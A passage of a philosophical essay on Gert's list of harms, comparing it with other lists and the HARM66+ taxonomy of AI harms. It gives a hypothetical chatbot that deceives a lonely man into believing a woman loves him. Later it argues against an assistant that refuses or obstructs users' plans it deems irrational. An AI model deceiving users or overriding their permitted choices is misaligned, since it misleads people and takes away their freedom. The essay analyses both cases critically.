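Under Gert's own test, harms are what people would avoid for themselves and their friends, which might seem to include being deceived but content. According to *Has the deceived businessman been deceiving philosophers?*, people who compare two equally happy lives usually prefer the one with less deception. If all rational people shared that preference, being deceived but content would be a sixth harm on Gert's list.

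*Happiness and Ignorance* (Blog of the APA, 2018), however, argues that a person who never discovers that his happiness rests on false beliefs really is happy. Everyone is ignorant of some unpleasant things, such as what other people say about them in private, so if ignorance made happiness false, hardly anyone would be truly happy. This is a good point about happiness, but it leaves open whether a happy person could be worse off than he thinks.

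In *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues describe experiments by Markus Kneer and Daniel Haybron that tested this. Participants read about a cheerful man and rated his life before and after learning that his family and friends secretly despised him. Their ratings depended mainly on how he felt. The deception made more difference when they judged whether he was "doing well" or had a "good life" than whether he was happy.

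Bronsteen and colleagues then ran their own study about a painter called Richard. They varied how happy he was, whether he had wanted to be a painter and how successful he became, changing one of these at a time. All three affected how well people thought his life had gone for him, but his happiness had an especially strong effect. So ordinary people seem to think that pleasure matters most but that other things matter too.

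The comparison of two lives may also be poor evidence. *Has the deceived businessman been deceiving philosophers?* argues that structural problems with the thought experiment make it unreliable. Readers may, for instance, find it hard not to imagine Delphine learning the truth. The philosopher Douglas Portmore used such a discovery to argue that the deception does make the businessman's life worse. If someone tells the businessman the truth on his deathbed, he should presumably be angry with the people who deceived him, not with the person who told him. It would also be odd for him to conclude that his life had gone well until that moment. Gert can explain the anger, since the deceivers took away the businessman's freedom to choose a different life. Gert can't so easily explain why a man who would have changed nothing should think less of his life.

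People disagree enough about these cases that Gert could reasonably leave contented deception off a list of things that *all* rational people avoid. The omission matters when a chatbot lets a lonely man believe he is writing to a woman who loves him. If he stays happy, the chatbot's developer can find a harm on the list only by arguing that the man has lost some freedom. Gert's moral rule against deception would still give the developer a reason to stop the chatbot from deceiving him.

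### What longer lists add

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg defined harm as a setback to a person's interests. His "welfare interests" include life, health, emotional stability, a minimal income, tolerable surroundings, some freedom from interference and the capacity to keep friends. Most of these fit under Gert's headings. Feinberg goes further than Gert by recognising "ulterior interests", a person's larger goals, such as writing a good novel or raising a family. A novelist is harmed if the only manuscript of her novel burns, even if she would have got no pleasure from finishing it. But that harm depends on what she wanted, so Feinberg's standard depends more on preferences than Gert's does.

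Martha Nussbaum lists ten capabilities that she thinks every government should guarantee its citizens. Besides life and health, they include imagination, practical reason, play, living with concern for nature, taking part in politics, and affiliation, which covers friendship and protection from humiliation. The natural-law philosopher John Finnis omits pleasure from his list of seven basic goods, which are life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion.

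Nussbaum and Finnis would probably disagree about the man who keeps his judgement but lets a chatbot make all his decisions. Nussbaum is concerned with what people are able to do, so the man may lack nothing as long as he could decide for himself. Finnis counts using one's own intelligence to shape one's life as a basic good in itself, and the man lacks it. The lists also differ about Delphine.

| List | Main additions to Gert's five harms | Is Delphine worse off? | What some people would reject |
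|---|---|---|---|
| Feinberg | Personal goals | Yes, if she wants a genuine marriage | Letting harm depend on those goals |
| Nussbaum | Affiliation, imagination, play, nature, politics | Probably, since she has no real chance of friendship with the people around her | The importance of play or politics |
| Finnis | Knowledge, friendship, beauty, religion | Yes, since she lacks both knowledge and friendship | Religion as a basic good |

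William Frankena's list is longer still. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* reports that it includes truth, beauty, friendship, a just distribution of goods and evils, and harmony in one's own life. His list would cover the mistaken mathematician and the unfairly rejected applicant as well as Delphine.

Each addition to the list covers more losses but also gives people another item to reject. Suppose 99 per cent of people accept each of Gert's five harms, and a developer adds five more that 90 per cent accept. If people's objections to different items are unrelated, about 95 per cent accept all five original harms, but only 56 per cent accept all ten. If the same people reject all the new items, 90 per cent could still accept the longer list. If different people reject each item, the figure could fall to 45 per cent.

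Finnis would reply that some additions to the list are hard to reject. Anyone who seriously argues that knowledge isn't worth having seems to think it's worth knowing that he is right. But this shows at most that he values knowing one truth. It doesn't show that Delphine's ignorance is bad for her.

According to Wordtrade, David Copp questioned whether any list is theoretically helpful unless something unifies it, such as a concept of harm. Without a unifying idea, it is hard for anyone extending Gert's list to say when to stop. Gert's answer is to include only what all rational people avoid. Another critic, Matthias Kettner, credited him with a "value esperanto" that philosophers with very different views can accept. Adding friendship and truth would make the list a better account of a good life, but would make it harder for those philosophers to agree on.

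### Comparing the list with a taxonomy of AI harms

Khan and Prithula propose a much longer list, HARM66+, with more than 66 types of harm in 11 categories. More than half of the types concern things other than individual people, such as ecosystems, companies and power grids. Khan and Prithula report that the list covers all the harms in a database of more than 1,500 AI incidents, and they also tested it on harms from 16 works of science fiction.

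The table applies Gert's definitions to the 11 categories. His list covers a category directly if most of the category's types are losses on the list, and indirectly if they matter mainly because they tend to cause such losses. Khan and Prithula assigned the scores, up to a maximum of 3, by judging how directly each of 11 ethical theories condemns each category.

| Category | Examples | Covered by Gert's list? | Score |
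|---|---|---|---|
| Physical or medical | Injury, disease | Directly | 2.91 |
| Psychological and cognitive | Mental illness, manipulation | Directly | 2.45 |
| Political, legal or expressional | Oppression, loss of choice | Directly | 2.27 |
| Social or relational | Isolation, loss of family bonds | Directly | 2.00 |
| Financial or occupational | Loss of money or a job | Directly | 1.91 |
| Social, cultural and political | Loss of trust in shared knowledge | Indirectly | 2.73 |
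| Physical infrastructure | Failure of water or transport | Indirectly | 2.36 |
| Economic and corporate | Unfair trade, lost business data | Indirectly | 2.27 |
| Reputational or identity | Defamation, loss of privacy | Indirectly | 2.09 |
| Digital and technological | Surveillance, cyberattacks | Indirectly | 1.64 |
| Environmental and ecological | Damage to plants and ecosystems | Not at all | 2.09 |

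By this count, the list covers five categories directly, five indirectly and one not at all. Some types don't fit their category's label. Animals feel pain, for example, so the list would cover cruelty to them if a developer decided to protect them. It also covers pollution, because pollution harms people. But it doesn't cover the extinction of a rare moss if nobody is affected.

The scores don't show that agreement falls as a list grows. The categories Gert's list covers directly average 2.31, and those it covers indirectly average 2.22. But these figures reflect how two researchers read eleven theories, not what people think. Theories can also condemn the same thing for different reasons.

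Khan and Prithula also concluded that every category is needed, because removing any one would leave some harms impossible to express without losing moral meaning. Gert could agree that "defamation" is more informative than "mental pain and lost opportunities" while denying that defamation is a separate basic harm. The detailed taxonomy is probably better for finding problems, because someone reviewing an essay-grading system might not think of damage to trust in academic degrees if asked only about five harms. It is less suited to adding up harm. Khan and Prithula note that a student's loss of control over decisions can fall under several types at once, so a developer who scored each type could count the same loss more than once.

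### Bad choices that are still rational

The account is also thin in another sense, because few choices count as irrational under it. A benefit to anyone can justify harming oneself, so a large enough benefit can make almost any self-harm rational. Suppose a mother gives up her savings, her sleep and most of her friends to look after an ungrateful adult son who could manage without her. Her help gives him pleasure and freedom, and plenty of otherwise sensible parents would do the same. Her sacrifice is therefore rationally allowed, although a good friend might well tell her to stop.

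Suikkanen, writing about Joshua Gert's version of the theory, finds it odd that so many acts should be both rational and immoral. If calling an act rational recommends it, people would be recommending and condemning the same acts. If it expresses only indifference, he thinks the practice would be quite useless. But people find it useful to know that something is legal, even though this doesn't recommend it. Calling an act rationally allowed can be useful in the same way, because others learn that they lack one possible ground for stepping in.

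Gert had a good reason to classify so few actions as irrational, since many people treat irrationality as grounds for overruling someone. Suppose a million people tell an assistant about plans that could hurt them. Using a narrow standard, the assistant classifies 1 per cent of the plans as irrational and is wrong about a tenth of those, so it misjudges 1,000 people. If it used a broader standard and classified 20 per cent as irrational, the same error rate would mean misjudging 20,000. The error rate would probably be higher, because the assistant would classify more borderline cases as irrational. If it refuses to help these people or tries to stop them, it takes away some of their freedom, which is one of the five harms.

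Gert made a similar argument about moral rules. He thought rational people would prohibit only acts that harm others or significantly raise their risk of harm, because this restricts freedom in few cases. A requirement to prevent harm wherever possible would leave people no freedom to pursue their own projects.

This defence applies to interference, but not to advice. The mother's lost savings, sleep and friendships are harms on Gert's list even if her son's benefit is an adequate reason for accepting them. An assistant can therefore warn her, without calling her irrational, that her money will run out in two years. It can also use Chang's idea that reasons have weights to point out that if she helped her son three days a week instead of seven, he might get most of the benefit and she could keep her friends.
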